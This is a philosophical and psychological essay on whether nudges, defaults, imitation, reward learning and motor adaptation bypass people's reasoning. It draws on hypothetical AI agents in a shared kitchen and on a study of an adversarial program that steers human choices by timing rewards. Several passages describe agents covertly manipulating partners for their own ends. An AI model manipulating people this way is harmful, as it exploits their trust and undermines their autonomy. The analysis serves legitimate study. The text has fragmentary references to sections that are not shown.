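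In one of Levy's examples, researchers described a patient to lung specialists and asked one group whether they would order a scan, and 54% said yes. They told another group that a scan had already been ordered but not yet done, and 71% let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same in both cases. Levy disagrees, because another doctor's decision to order the scan is itself evidence that the patient needs one. An undecided doctor who thinks colleagues get such decisions right 70% of the time should now think there is a 70% chance that the scan is justified.

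But the doctors may also have let the scan go ahead because cancelling it would have been a nuisance. Levy has shown that they could have had a good reason to follow the default, but we would need to know more about them to say whether that was why they followed it.

Ballot papers are a harder case for Levy. Candidates at the top have a small advantage. In Australia, where voters must number every candidate, by one estimate 0.7% of votes come from people who number them from top to bottom. The order is alphabetical or decided by lot, so it is no evidence of who would govern well. Levy suggests that people take the top place as an implied recommendation. The mechanism has the right function but fails in this setting. He adds that the effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, which suggests that people disregard the order when they have better information.

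Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy but finds a gap in the argument. A tobacco advertisement can draw attention to the fact that some attractive people smoke, which is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy could say that the smoker's mechanism has misfired too. But unless we know independently what the mechanism is and what it is for, we could explain away any failure in this way.

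Levy's definition also leaves open whether someone responded to reasons on a particular occasion. The voter who numbers from the top may be using a mechanism that usually tracks good advice, so by his definition the ballot paper hasn't bypassed their reasoning. But the reasons test applies to the vote itself, and the voter fails it because they would have numbered the paper the same way if the two best candidates had swapped places with the two worst.

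### Better results from the same habit

In his 2019 defence of nudging, Andreas Schmidt separates two charges that critics often treat as one: that nudges work through irrational processes, and that they make people less rational. He rejects both, using what he calls an ecological view of rationality. On this view, a way of deciding is rational in an environment if it reliably gets the person what they want there, given the kind of mind they have.

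Suppose a diner wants healthy lunches but takes whatever is at eye level. In their town, three out of ten canteens put healthy food at eye level, so the diner's habit succeeds 30% of the time. After a campaign, nine out of ten do, and it succeeds 90% of the time. On Schmidt's view, the campaign has made the diner's decisions more rational, although the diner's thinking has not changed.

Waldron could accept these figures and still object that nobody has taught the diner anything. A diner who moves to another town may go back to 30%. Whether the habit counts as rational therefore depends on which canteens "the environment" includes.

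Schmidt's defence gives more support to the ethics of nudging than to the claim that nudges don't bypass reasoning. A habit can reliably serve someone's goals even if they don't weigh anything when they act on it. The diner might be happy with that, since few people want to deliberate over every lunch.

### Putting evidence where people will read it

Some nudges are meant to make people think harder. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy defends "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to real evidence. For example, someone might reject a scientific finding from a political opponent but consider it if it came from a source they like, so a nudger could choose a source that person likes.

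Geoff Keeling objected that even nudges like this may fail to respect autonomy. He described a government that requires newspapers to publish articles from a different political perspective, and argued that this fails to take readers seriously as people who can decide for themselves which evidence to weigh. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, answered that if the policy is secret, the problem is the deception, which defenders of nudging needn't support. If the policy is open, readers can decide whether to read the articles, and any objection to exposing them to unwanted information would apply equally to arguing with them.

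Levy's answer is convincing about the reader's reasoning, because someone who reads an article and weighs it up has reasoned about it, however it reached them. But the trips through the passage behind the stove also gave the person something real to reason about. If the government picks only the weakest articles from the other side, even readers who think carefully may end up with a worse picture than before. Levy accepts that nudges can threaten autonomy when people use them deceptively, and he points out that arguments can too.

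### A thirst drug in the cafeteria

Thomas Douglas, another philosopher, asks what else these defences would allow. He imagines a prison cafeteria so cool that the prisoners drink too little. To make them thirstier, the staff spray a drug into the air, a hormone that the body produces when it is short of water. The staff explain what they are doing and why, but prisoners who object have nowhere else to eat.

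Thirst usually helps people get what they want, such as staying healthy, so Schmidt can't easily call it an irrational process. If most of the prisoners would be better off drinking more, the drug even makes their decisions more rational on his account. The drug may also satisfy a version of Levy's account. The staff use it because they think the prisoners have a reason to drink, and we can suppose that it works more strongly on those who are more dehydrated, so that prisoners with more reason to drink respond more strongly.

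Yet most people would hesitate to say that spraying prisoners with a hormone treats them as rational agents. Douglas concludes that defenders of nudging must either find a relevant difference between the hormone and the fruit or accept that intervening in people's brains without their consent sometimes treats them as rational agents.

The drug acts on the body, while the prisoners see the fruit. But Douglas notes that seeing and hearing also involve physical processes, and a thirsty prisoner can still stop and think about whether to drink. In his more favourable version, the drug would pass all three of our tests, because the response depends on how much the prisoner needs water, the staff have disclosed their plan, and anyone can leave the cup alone. Nobody asked the prisoners before changing their body chemistry, which is a good objection, but it concerns consent and would stand even if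 their reasoning worked perfectly.

### Why people stay with a default

Levy and his critics could settle more of their dispute if they knew what makes nudges work. Defaults are a good place to look because researchers have studied them so much. *Default pull* lists several explanations, which are compatible with each other:

- Implied recommendation: people think that whoever set the default believes it is a good choice.
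- Reference point: people treat the default as what they already have, so leaving it feels like a loss.
- Saved effort: changing to something else takes time or money.
- Inattention: people don't notice that they have a choice.

For a hypothetical employee, joining a pension plan means giving up £100 of pay a month for a pension they value at £150 a month. They feel each pound lost as strongly as two pounds gained. If they start outside the plan, joining feels like gaining £150 and losing £200, so they stay out. If they start inside it, leaving feels like gaining £100 and losing £300, so they stay in. Whether they end up in the plan therefore depends on where the employer started them, even though their pay and preferences are the same in both cases.

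These explanations differ in how far the employee is responding to reasons. Someone who finds the two options about equally good is right to avoid an afternoon of paperwork. A recommendation is a reason if the person who makes it is well informed and well meaning. An employee who never opened the letter hasn't responded to any reason. The employee with the reference point is in between, since they weigh the pay against the pension, but how much weight they give each depends on where they happened to start.

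*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments, on organ donation and retirement saving, that tested whether defaults imply recommendations. Among participants who played policymakers, those willing to donate their own organs were more likely to make donation the default. Other participants, who were told which default a policymaker had chosen, thought that a policymaker who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and more likely to believe that people ought to donate.

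*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* later repeated parts of this work with 602 people in the United States. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plans before collecting data. It added a group whose policymakers set no default, and people drew conclusions about those policymakers' attitudes too. They also saw having no default as more like a default of not enrolling than a default of enrolling. Likewise, a person may wonder why a plate has appeared beside their elbow but assume nobody arranged one that stays on the rack.

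These studies show that people can read a recommendation into a default, but it is less clear how often they do so when no researcher is asking them about policymakers. In an experiment by Margaret Neale and three colleagues, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018), people who were trying to influence others often didn't use defaults to do it. A default may therefore be an accident or a convenience more often than the people who follow it suppose.

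McKenzie, Liersch and Sher apply the same explanation to wording in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*. Speakers tend to choose words that convey something relevant to the decision, so listeners are often right to respond to that choice. The patient whose doctor told her that ten per cent of people die during the treatment may have heard a warning. If so, she was right that he wanted her to refuse but wrong about his reason, which was that the treatment was futile.

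### How strong defaults are, and for whom

The meta-analysis *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a plain summary of the analysis, calls defaults a strong tool on average.

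White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that 98% of the variation between study results in this meta-analysis reflected real differences in the effect rather than chance, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. So defaults probably don't all work in the same way.

Researchers also disagree about how well nudges work on average. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues found a clear average effect across many kinds of nudge. Maier and colleagues replied that the evidence for this effect disappears after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for successful experiments to be published more often than failures. Resolving this dispute wouldn't show what happens in the mind of someone on whom a nudge does work.

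Experiments that vary the conditions under which people choose are more useful for that. White and colleagues ran four, one with a nationally representative sample, on defaults that commit people to doing something desirable unless they opt out. These defaults had a bigger advantage when people had little time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or nonexistent.

A critic of nudges would expect this result, because people in a hurry have less chance to reason. But Levy answers this objection when discussing people who are tired or doing several things at once. He argues that someone who can't examine a question properly is temporarily less expert, so they should rely more on other people's advice. For example, a tourist with two minutes to catch a train can sensibly follow the crowd to the platform, even if they would read the timetable with half an hour to spare.

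We could separate the two explanations by telling hurried people that a coin toss set the default. If they had been relying on the default as advice, they should now ignore it. If they still choose it, haste has made them depend on something else.

Other researchers keep people's minds busy, for instance by making them remember a number while they choose. If nudges worked mainly on people who aren't thinking, they should work better under this load. De Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021), in *Nudgeability*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the effects of nudges don't depend on whether people are thinking quickly or carefully. This is hard to reconcile with the finding about time pressure. Perhaps a shortage of time prevents people from looking up facts about the options, while remembering a number leaves them with the facts they already have.

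The review also concluded that nudges can't get people to choose something they don't want. If that is right, nudged people partly pass the reasons test, because their response depends on whether they like the option. A player who dislikes plating, for example, will push the plate away. But nudges can still readily steer people who have no strong preference, such as a player who doesn't mind either job.

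### Telling people about the nudge

Researchers have also investigated the mechanism by announcing a nudge to see if it still works. Loewenstein and colleagues in 2015, and Bruns and colleagues in 2018, found that defaults still influenced people who knew about them. Kroese and colleagues found that placing healthy food where people would notice it worked equally well whether or not they disclosed why they had put it there. De Ridder and colleagues concluded in their review that the effects of nudges don't depend on people being unaware of them.

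This is good evidence against the idea that nudges work only while people are unaware of them, but much weaker evidence about which process is responsible. The table shows what we would expect from a default that works through only one process and has a purpose people approve of.

| How the default works | People learn its purpose | People learn that a coin toss set it | Everyone must tick a box to stay or leave |
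|---|---|---|---|
| Implied recommendation | Survives | Fades | Survives |
| Reference point | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Saved effort | Survives | Survives | Fades |
| Inattention | Fades | Fades | Fades |

An announcement rules out inattention because it makes people notice the choice. The effect should survive in each of the other cases, including when people follow a sensible recommendation or irrationally overvalue what they start with. The other two experiments would distinguish between these cases.

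Douglas uses the results on announced nudges against Levy. He distinguishes perceiving a recommendation from recognising one. Suppose that whenever a woman finds a café's receipt on the pavement, she assumes someone dropped it to recommend the café. Occasionally she will be right, but even then she hasn't recognised the recommendation, because she would have assumed there was one anyway. Douglas argues that if nudged people recognised recommendations, making the nudger's intentions clear should strengthen the effect, but most studies have found that it doesn't.

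The argument has some force, but there are other explanations. Most customers may have already guessed why the fruit was at eye level, so the announcement told them nothing new. Or it may have persuaded some customers and annoyed others. If it persuaded five in a hundred and put off another five, the total would stay the same even though ten people had responded to it.

Small differences are also easy to miss. Suppose 60% of people choose the default without an announcement and 50% with one. By the usual statistical standard, an experiment with 100 people in each group would fail to detect that difference about 70% of the time.

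The wording of the announcement matters too. A shop that says "We put the fruit here to help you eat well" discloses a purpose that most customers share. A shop could instead announce that it puts crisps at eye level because they make the most profit. A nudge that still works after the first announcement might not work after the second, and only the second tells customers that the shop's interests differ from their own.

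### Something has to be nearest

In an early essay, Thaler and Sunstein argue that influencing people's choices is often unavoidable, because somebody has to make a decision that affects what others choose. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and an employer has to decide what happens to staff who don't return a form. If people's habits will steer them anyway, Thaler and Sunstein would rather they be steered toward good choices.

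Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable. But they still see an important difference when someone does it on purpose, because that imposes one person's will on another. Similarly, passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately shoves his rival off the train.

Neither side of this exchange settles how arranging objects influences a player. A player who grabs whatever plate is nearest isn't reasoning about the choice, whether an agent put the plate there to steer them or a waiter left it by mistake. That remains true however often waiters leave plates around.

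Levy's argument gives intention a different role. An arrangement that nobody chose for its effect on the person, such as a ballot order decided by lot, contains no recommendation, and anyone who treats it as one is mistaken. If a well-informed and well-meaning person chose the arrangement, people can learn something from it, so deliberate arrangement can engage their reasoning better than accident does. This is a stronger defence than saying that influence is inevitable, but it applies only if the arranger can be trusted.

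Some arrangement is inevitable because the plates in the kitchen have to stand somewhere, but the agent does not have to predict what this particular person will do with a plate in each position and choose the position accordingly. It could leave the plates on the rack by the door, in the same place for everybody.

### Reading the plate as advice

Researchers call moving a plate closer to someone a proximity nudge. *Beyond Discrete Choices* describes the principle behind nudges in general as making the desired behaviour easier, and on that description the person who takes the plate is saving effort. Krijnen (2018) adds that people facing a set of options are "social sensemakers", who often try to work out why someone has presented the options that way. The person may therefore wonder why their partner moved the plate.

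Suppose the partner thinks there is a 50% chance that plating would be better for them. An agent that wants what the partner wants, and judges correctly 80% of the time, brings a plate in 80% of the cases where plating is better for them and 20% of the cases where it isn't. When a plate arrives, the partner should raise their estimate to 80%. If the agent wants the opposite, the rates are reversed and the partner should lower their estimate to 20%. If the agent moves plates only to clear space, the estimate should stay at 50%.

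Usually the person can't be sure which kind of agent they are dealing with. If it wants what they want with probability p and otherwise wants the opposite, then after seeing the plate they should think there is a 0.2 + 0.6p chance that plating is better. If they need that chance to be above 60% before changing jobs, they have to be more than two-thirds sure that the agent wants what they want. Looking helpful isn't a good enough reason to follow the plate as a recommendation if they are less sure than that.

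An agent can provide information without meaning to recommend anything, just as a queue outside a bakery is evidence of good bread. The reward-maximising agent in the first kitchen example gave up 0.3 soups to move the plate, which raised the chance of plating from 20% to 70%. Moving the plate is better than carrying on as before only if plating adds more than 0.6 soups to the round. A person who knew how the agent decides could therefore infer from the move that, according to the agent's model, plating would add at least that much.

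This still might not be enough to justify plating. If the person enjoys fetching onions as much as getting one extra soup, they need to know whether plating adds 0.7 soups or two, but the plate looks the same either way. The agent may also want soup but give no weight to what the person enjoys.

Someone could also take the plate for a reason unconnected with the agent. An experimenter could test this by saying that a passing waiter had left it there by accident. A person who had read the plate as a recommendation would then go back to the onions, unless taking it also saved them enough walking to be worthwhile, while a person who takes whatever is nearest would still pick it up.

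Parmer warns that people who design nudges can rely on other people's sound reasoning and still direct it towards their own ends. Suppose another agent loses reward for every step it walks and gains none when the team serves soup. It puts a plate next to the person to avoid walking to the serving counter. The person remembers how earlier partners behaved, concludes that plating must be good for the team, and keeps carrying soup while the agent stays by the onions.

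## Imitation and learning outside deliberate control

The person who keeps carrying soup for a lazy agent has misread the plate, but they did try to work out what it meant. People also change their behavior without interpreting anything. A listener folds their arms because a friend just did, and someone who climbs the same stairs every day lifts their feet to the right height without deciding to. An agent that could trigger such changes might bypass a person's reasoning in the strict sense.

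It might do so through imitation, through rewards, or through the corrections that the body makes to its own movements.

### Copying an opponent's hand

Seeing someone make a movement makes the observer more likely to make it too, even without instructions or a reward. Psychologists call this automatic imitation. People often have good reasons to copy each other, so it is hard to show that the imitation is automatic. Belot, Crawford and Heyes (2013), in *Players of Matching Pennies automatically imitate opponents’ gestures against strong incentives*, therefore set up a game in which copying could lose people money.

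In each game, two students opened or closed a hand on a count of three. One won 10p if their gestures matched, and the other won 10p if they differed. One player wore a blindfold. When the blindfolded player happened to move slightly early, the sighted player might see the gesture just before making their own.

The sighted players matched their opponents in 52.1% of games when matching won them money, and in 50.7% when it lost them money. If they had only been following their incentives, the second figure should have been below 50%. Let d be the share of games in which the sighted player had time to respond deliberately, and c the share in which they had time only to copy automatically. In all other games, the gestures match half the time by chance. The expected matching rates are then:

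- 0.5 + d/2 + c/2 when matching wins money;
- 0.5 − d/2 + c/2 when matching loses money.

Subtracting one from the other gives about 1.4% for d, so c is about 2.8%. On this estimate, automatic copying was twice as common as deliberate responses, though both were rare.

The 50.7% was not significantly above chance by itself (p = 0.29). Comparing the first ten games of each round with the last ten gives better evidence. Sighted players tended to copy in the first ten games whether or not they had an incentive to, but by the last ten the automatic copying had disappeared and they followed their incentives. So knowing the rules didn't stop the copying, but practice did. Belot and colleagues suggest that players learned to look away from the other player's hand when they needed to differ from it, or that experience formed a new link between seeing a hand open and closing one's own.

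The 54 students had much more to lose by copying than players in an earlier rock-paper-scissors experiment, but copying still cost them very little. Each student played 40 sighted games in which matching lost them money. At an automatic copying rate of 2.8%, a student would have copied about once in those games and lost about 6p on average.

Researchers also disagree about how often such games can reveal copying. Belot and colleagues report that Aczel, Bago and Foldes failed to find it in rock-paper-scissors, and attribute this to a rule that made players move their fists in time with the count. Researchers who later filmed such games concluded that more than 80% of the data was irrelevant to automatic behaviour, and that gestures from earlier games also affected the players.

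The tendency to copy another person's pace may be easier to exploit. In *Unintended imitation affects success in a competitive game* (Naber, Vaziri Pashkam and Nakayama, 2013), two players competed for money by hitting targets on a touchscreen. Their reaction times and movements became closely synchronised, and players imitated slow opponents even though they won money by being fast. An agent that handled the onions slowly might slow its partner in the same way.

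Belot and colleagues also describe how someone could use automatic imitation to steer a partner. In their hypothetical example, two people each choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If the second person has so little time that they copy the first without thinking, the first can get them to cooperate by cooperating. The effect actually measured was a slight change in which way a hand moved. In the kitchen, an agent that reaches for a plate might make its partner's hand start towards one, but the partner would have several seconds to change their mind before serving any soup.

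### Steps that do nothing

Young children copy much longer sequences of actions, including actions that achieve nothing. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) first trained 63 children aged three to five to notice useless actions. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of household containers, adding pointless steps such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He praised the children when they identified these steps as silly. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle object, again adding a useless step. He told the child to get the turtle out however they liked, then left the room.

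The children tended to repeat the useless step. Compared with children who had never seen him open the object, their odds of doing so were 147 times as high on one object and about 5 times as high on the object with the weakest effect. Children who had been best at spotting silly actions copied just as much as the others.

Lyons and colleagues then tried to stop the children from copying the useless steps. They told the children the study was over, and the experimenter, apparently in a hurry, asked them to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. The children still copied the useless steps, though less often on one of the three objects. The researchers warned another 29 children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra" and told them to do only what they had to. These children copied about as often as those who had received no warning.

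The researchers propose that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as evidence of how it works. When an adult pulls out a bolt, the child comes to believe that the bolt has to come out. The warning fails because the child doesn't think pulling the bolt is silly.

To test this, Lyons and colleagues used an object in two halves, with the useless action performed on one half and the turtle inside the other. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. When the halves stood apart, so that nothing done to one could affect the other, children copied it no more than those who had seen no demonstration. Children were also selective about technique. When the adult turned a metal cage by an awkward handle on top, 78% of the children who copied him found an easier way to turn it.

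Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a different explanation, in which children see the extra steps as a rule of the activity. They think everyone should follow the rule, so leaving out a step is a mistake even if the turtle would come out anyway. This also explains why the warning failed, since a child who thinks the bolt is part of the game wouldn't consider it extra.

*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014) supports the rule explanation, at least for older children. In the study, 94 children aged five to eight watched someone perform useless actions on familiar objects that needed little working out. Copying increased with age, and children who copied a useless action tended to rate it as less sensible than did those who left it out. They are therefore unlikely to have copied it because they thought it was necessary.

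Adults also copy useless actions. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, someone posing as a zoo visitor opened a transparent puzzle box using some obviously useless steps, then walked away. Most of the adults and children who watched repeated those steps, although nobody had taught them and they didn't know they were in an experiment.

Copying may also start out automatic and become more of a choice. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, but preferred the kind one's method once they knew more than one way to do the task.

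Under both explanations of the useless steps, the demonstration changes a belief and the child acts sensibly on it. Suppose an agent taps the soup pot twice before every serving and its partner begins to do the same. If the partner thinks tapping releases the lid, showing them that the lid lifts off without it should be enough. If they think tapping is how things are done in this kitchen, they will need to hear that nobody minds if they skip it. A general warning to avoid unnecessary steps would not help in either case. This copying bypasses reasoning less than the slight hand movement in the matching game does, even though it looks mindless and resists warnings.

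### Learning from rewards

In the first kitchen example, the agent could also work faster in rounds when the person plates, so that those rounds go better. The person might notice this and think about why, or they might drift towards plating because it has tended to go well.

Psychologists and computer scientists describe this drift with a simple rule. The learner keeps a value for each option. After choosing an option, they move its value a fraction of the way towards the reward they just received. If the fraction is 0.3:

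new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward − old value)

Suppose the values of plating and fetching onions both start at zero, and the person then plates five times and gets a reward of 1 each time. The value of plating rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76 and then 0.83, while the value of fetching onions stays at zero.

A second formula turns the values into choices:

chance of plating = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3 × (value of plating − value of onions)))

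The 3 is the slope, which sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. When the values are equal, the chance of plating is 50%. After the five rewards, it is about 92%.

The rule takes in the reward as a number and changes only the value. It doesn't represent why the reward came, so five good rounds that the agent arranged have the same effect as five that went well because the orders were easy. If a person learned only in this way, telling them that the agent had been arranging the rewards would make no difference until the rewards changed. Even then, they would adjust slowly. After five more rounds of plating with no reward, the value would fall to 0.14, and they would still choose plating 60% of the time.

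Such a learner partly passes the reasons test. If plating becomes a bad idea and the rewards fall as a result, they will eventually stop. But if the agent controls the rewards, it can keep them plating even when there are no customers left to serve.

### An adversary with fifty rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested how far someone who controls the rewards can steer people. They trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, called an adversary, to steer the network's choices towards a target.

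The game had 100 rounds. In each, the player chose between a left and a right square, then saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary's goal was to get the player to choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Players saw only what was behind the square they chose, so the adversary mostly put rewards behind the target square when it predicted the player would choose that square, and behind the other square when it predicted the player would miss them.

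Dezfouli and colleagues tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time on average. If these people had responded only to the total number of rewards assigned to each square, we would expect them to choose it 50% of the time.

The researchers had also trained an adversary against artificial players that learned by a value-updating rule like the one above. It got those players to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the network trained on people to do so only 58% of the time. The adversary trained against people did even worse with the artificial players, at 55%. So the simple rule leaves out something important about how people choose.

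The method also worked in two other tasks:

- People had to press the space bar whenever they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary only rearranged when the rare shapes appeared, without seeing what people did. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.
- In a trust game, people could send money to the adversary, which received three times the amount and chose how much to return. An adversary that wanted as much money as possible repaid generously at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. Another version, which wanted both sides to earn the same, reduced the gap between them.

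Of these, the shape task comes closest to bypassing people's reasoning. People pressed the space bar at the wrong moment because their attention lapsed, not because they had concluded they should, and the adversary gained from those lapses. In the trust game, by contrast, the generous early repayments gave people a reason to expect more, as in strategic teaching.

The squares are harder to classify. Suppose a player has chosen left 40 times and won 15 times, and has chosen right 10 times and won once. Starting from a uniform prior, they would estimate a 38% chance of winning on the left and 17% on the right, so they should keep choosing left. They can't know that many of the rewards on the right appeared while they were choosing left. Like the person who watched the agent's well-timed trips through the passage, they are reasoning from selected evidence. Both a careful statistician and someone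 who learned by the value rule could therefore choose the target square 70% of the time.

In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues later looked for signs of this kind of steering in people's choices. They fitted very small neural networks to these choices and examined the preference that each modelled person settled into when no reward came. Under the adversary, this preference changed sign, from −0.24 to 1.11. About 36% of people resisted the steering, and they had been close to indifferent at the start. The researchers propose checking the records of services that control rewards and flagging users whose settled preference moves outside the normal range. Such a check could detect steering, but it would not show whether the people being steered are reasoning about their rewards.

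### Does learning from rewards require awareness?

Some psychologists doubt that rewards ever change adults' behaviour without their awareness. William Brewer argued in 1974 that conditioning in adults depends on awareness. In his view, people notice which events go together, form expectations, and act on them. In 2009, Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Peter Lovibond argued similarly that people learn these connections by forming beliefs about them, rather than through a separate mechanism that links events automatically.

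If they are right, a person who gradually chooses plating more often has concluded that plating goes well, even if the value rule predicts all of that person's choices.

Asking people what they noticed won't easily settle this, because they may have noticed something the question didn't cover, or forgotten it by the time someone asks. A person who does report the connection may have noticed it only after their behaviour changed. For example, someone who finds themselves plating every round could look back, see that those rounds went well, and give that as the explanation.

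A person can also know that rounds go faster when they plate without knowing that the agent speeds up on purpose, so the influence could still fail the disclosure test.

### Telling a reasoner from a habit learner

It's often impossible to tell from a record of choices and rewards whether someone is reasoning or learning by habit. Someone who thinks that conditions in the kitchen keep changing has good reason to give recent rounds more weight than old ones. Their estimates could follow the value rule exactly, even if they thought about each one. Such a reasoner and a habit learner would both plate 92% of the time after five good rounds.

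New information could distinguish a reasoner from a pure habit learner, as it could distinguish drivers who reason about a car from drivers who have only learned which move scores well. If the agent truthfully says that it will no longer work faster when the person plates, a reasoner who believes this and has no other preference should return to 50% in the next round, while a pure habit learner would stay at 92%.

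Psychologists use the same idea in devaluation tests. They train someone to do something for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the person still does it before learning from experience that it is no longer worth doing. For example, the person might learn to press a button that delivers tomatoes. The experimenter then announces that customers now want only onion soup. Someone who presses the button to get tomatoes should stop at once, while someone who presses it out of habit will carry on.

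Another kind of test adds a step between the choice and the reward. Suppose the kitchen has two hatches. Soup sent through the left hatch goes to the table by the window 80% of the time and to the table by the door 20%. The right hatch does the reverse. The person sends a soup through the left hatch, and it goes to the table by the door, where the customer leaves a tip.

A learner who only updates the value of what they did will now favour the left hatch. With the same fraction and slope as before, and values starting at zero, they will choose it about 71% of the time. A planner who has seen the same events but works out where the tip came from will favour the right hatch, because it usually leads to the door. If the planner updates the value of the table instead, they will choose the left hatch about 37% of the time.

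Many people would probably fall somewhere in between. Planning also needn't be conscious, so passing these tests shows that someone responds to reasons, not necessarily that they deliberate. We would still learn more about the game with the squares from these tests than from the 70% figure. Halfway through, an experimenter could tell players that the other square had been yielding rewards while they weren't choosing it, and see what they chose next.

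### The hand that corrects itself

Researchers have done something very similar with movement, and people kept making the corrections even after hearing the truth. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006), people turned their wrists to move a cursor to targets on a screen. After they had practised normally, the researchers rotated the cursor's path 45° anticlockwise, so that they missed. The researchers then told one group about the rotation and how to counter it by aiming at the next target, 45° clockwise.

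This worked immediately, but as these people continued, they began to miss again, by larger and larger amounts. In interviews afterwards, all of them said they were frustrated at getting worse, and none understood their errors.

Taylor and Ivry (2011), in *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, explain the drift by distinguishing two errors. One is the gap between the cursor and the target, which the strategy reduces to zero. The other is the gap between the cursor and where the person aimed, which stays at 45°. The person doesn't care about the second error, but their motor system uses it to correct the next movement.

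In their simulations, each movement corrects 2% of the remaining error. If the person keeps aiming at the neighbouring target, the accumulated correction after n movements is 45 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) degrees, or about 20° after 30 movements. Since the strategy alone had already put the cursor on the target, the person now misses by that amount.

The correction happened about as fast in people who used the strategy as in a second group who were given no strategy and aimed at the target. It also persisted after the rotation ended, so people in both groups kept missing for some time even though Mazzoni and Krakauer had told them it was off. People could abandon the strategy itself much more easily. In a separate condition with no rotation, people who had been aiming at the neighbouring target for a while returned to normal within one movement.

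The philosophical paper *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* describes the use of a strategy in this task as practical reasoning. On that description, the participants reasoned well. They understood the rotation, chose a suitable aim and dropped it when it stopped being useful, while another process altered their movements and made them miss. This correction fails the reasons test because it continued even when it was defeating their purpose. It also fails the control test, since they were trying to hit the target and couldn't prevent the correction. Of the influences discussed so far, this one provides the best evidence of bypassing in the strict sense.

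This automatic correction has limits, however. Taylor and Ivry had people make 320 movements under the rotation, more than Mazzoni and Krakauer did. The drift never came close to 45°, and people eventually changed where they aimed to offset it. The drift was also much smaller when the screen showed no neighbouring targets to aim at. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (Wilterson and Taylor, 2021) found that the automatic part of the learning levelled off even when people trained for five days in a row. So people could compensate for the correction once they noticed its effects, even though knowing about the rotation hadn't prevented it.

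### Carrying a pot with a robot

Suppose a person and a robot carry a full pot of soup across the kitchen, and the robot always pulls a little to the left. After several trips, the person will probably push to the right automatically. If the robot then stops pulling, the pot will swing to the right and the soup may spill. If the robot first said "I'm about to stop," the person could slow down or brace themselves, but their first few steps could still go wrong.

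This is an inference from cursor experiments, in which nothing pushed back against the hand. But it fits earlier research that Mazzoni and Krakauer cite, in which people with and without declarative memory (memory for facts and events) learned to move against unfamiliar forces at the same rate. It may also help explain why people steered Tian and colleagues' robot arm better after it had exaggerated its drift, yet didn't report understanding it any better.

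A robot that shares a load can therefore steer its partner's movements in a way the partner can't resist just by deciding to. Explaining the pull in advance might even produce the pattern from the cursor experiments. A person told "I pull left, so push right" could carry the pot straight for the first few trips, then push too far as their arms also begin to correct automatically.

The person's arms may adapt to the robot's pull, but the person can still choose to put the pot down, ask the robot to stop, or go back to fetching onions. The robot would need another method to get them to take over the plating. It can also use the adaptation to protect them by reducing its pull a little on each trip instead of letting go all at once, which gives their arms time to readjust before the pot swings.

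## Explicit advice compared with action

A warning may not stop a partner's arms from pushing too far, but plating is a deliberate choice, so the agent could simply ask for it. Asking may engage the partner's reasoning no more than a well-placed plate would, depending on what the words add.

### Showing and telling

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes natural meaning from nonnatural meaning. Spots can naturally mean measles, and it would be contradictory to say that a boy's spots meant measles but he didn't have measles. Three rings of a bell can nonnaturally mean that a bus is full, and they still mean that if the conductor has miscounted and there is a seat left.

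He explains the second kind through the speaker's intentions. Roughly, the speaker wants to produce some response in the audience, and wants them to respond partly because they recognise this intention.

Suppose the agent in the soup kitchen wants its partner to know that the soup is done. It can lift the lid so that they see the soup, or it can say "the soup is done". Lifting the lid works even if the partner thinks the agent did it by accident, because they can judge the soup for themselves. Saying it works only if the partner realises that the agent is telling them something and trusts the agent.

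An agent can also use an object to tell its partner something, as the conductor uses the bell. When the agent puts down a plate, catches its partner's eye and waits, it wants the partner to recognize the request. It isn't telling the partner anything if it hopes they will take the plate without wondering why the plate is there.

In 2005, the philosopher Richard Moran compared telling someone something to giving them your word. A speaker who tells you that the soup is done takes responsibility for that being true. If the soup is raw, you can complain that they told you otherwise. If the agent only lifted the lid and you wrongly concluded that the soup was done, it could reply that it was letting out steam.

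Advice reveals the speaker's aim, makes a claim the listener can question, and leaves someone answerable if the claim is false. When the speaker is a machine, the people who built or deployed it may have to answer for the claim.

But following advice also takes trust that a demonstration may not need. If the agent is right about soup nine times out of ten, someone relying only on its word shouldn't be more than 90% sure. Someone who looks into the pot can be surer, and may disagree with the agent about how soft an onion should be. A demonstration has this advantage only when the person can see what matters, and the person watching the passage couldn't.

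### Turning the table

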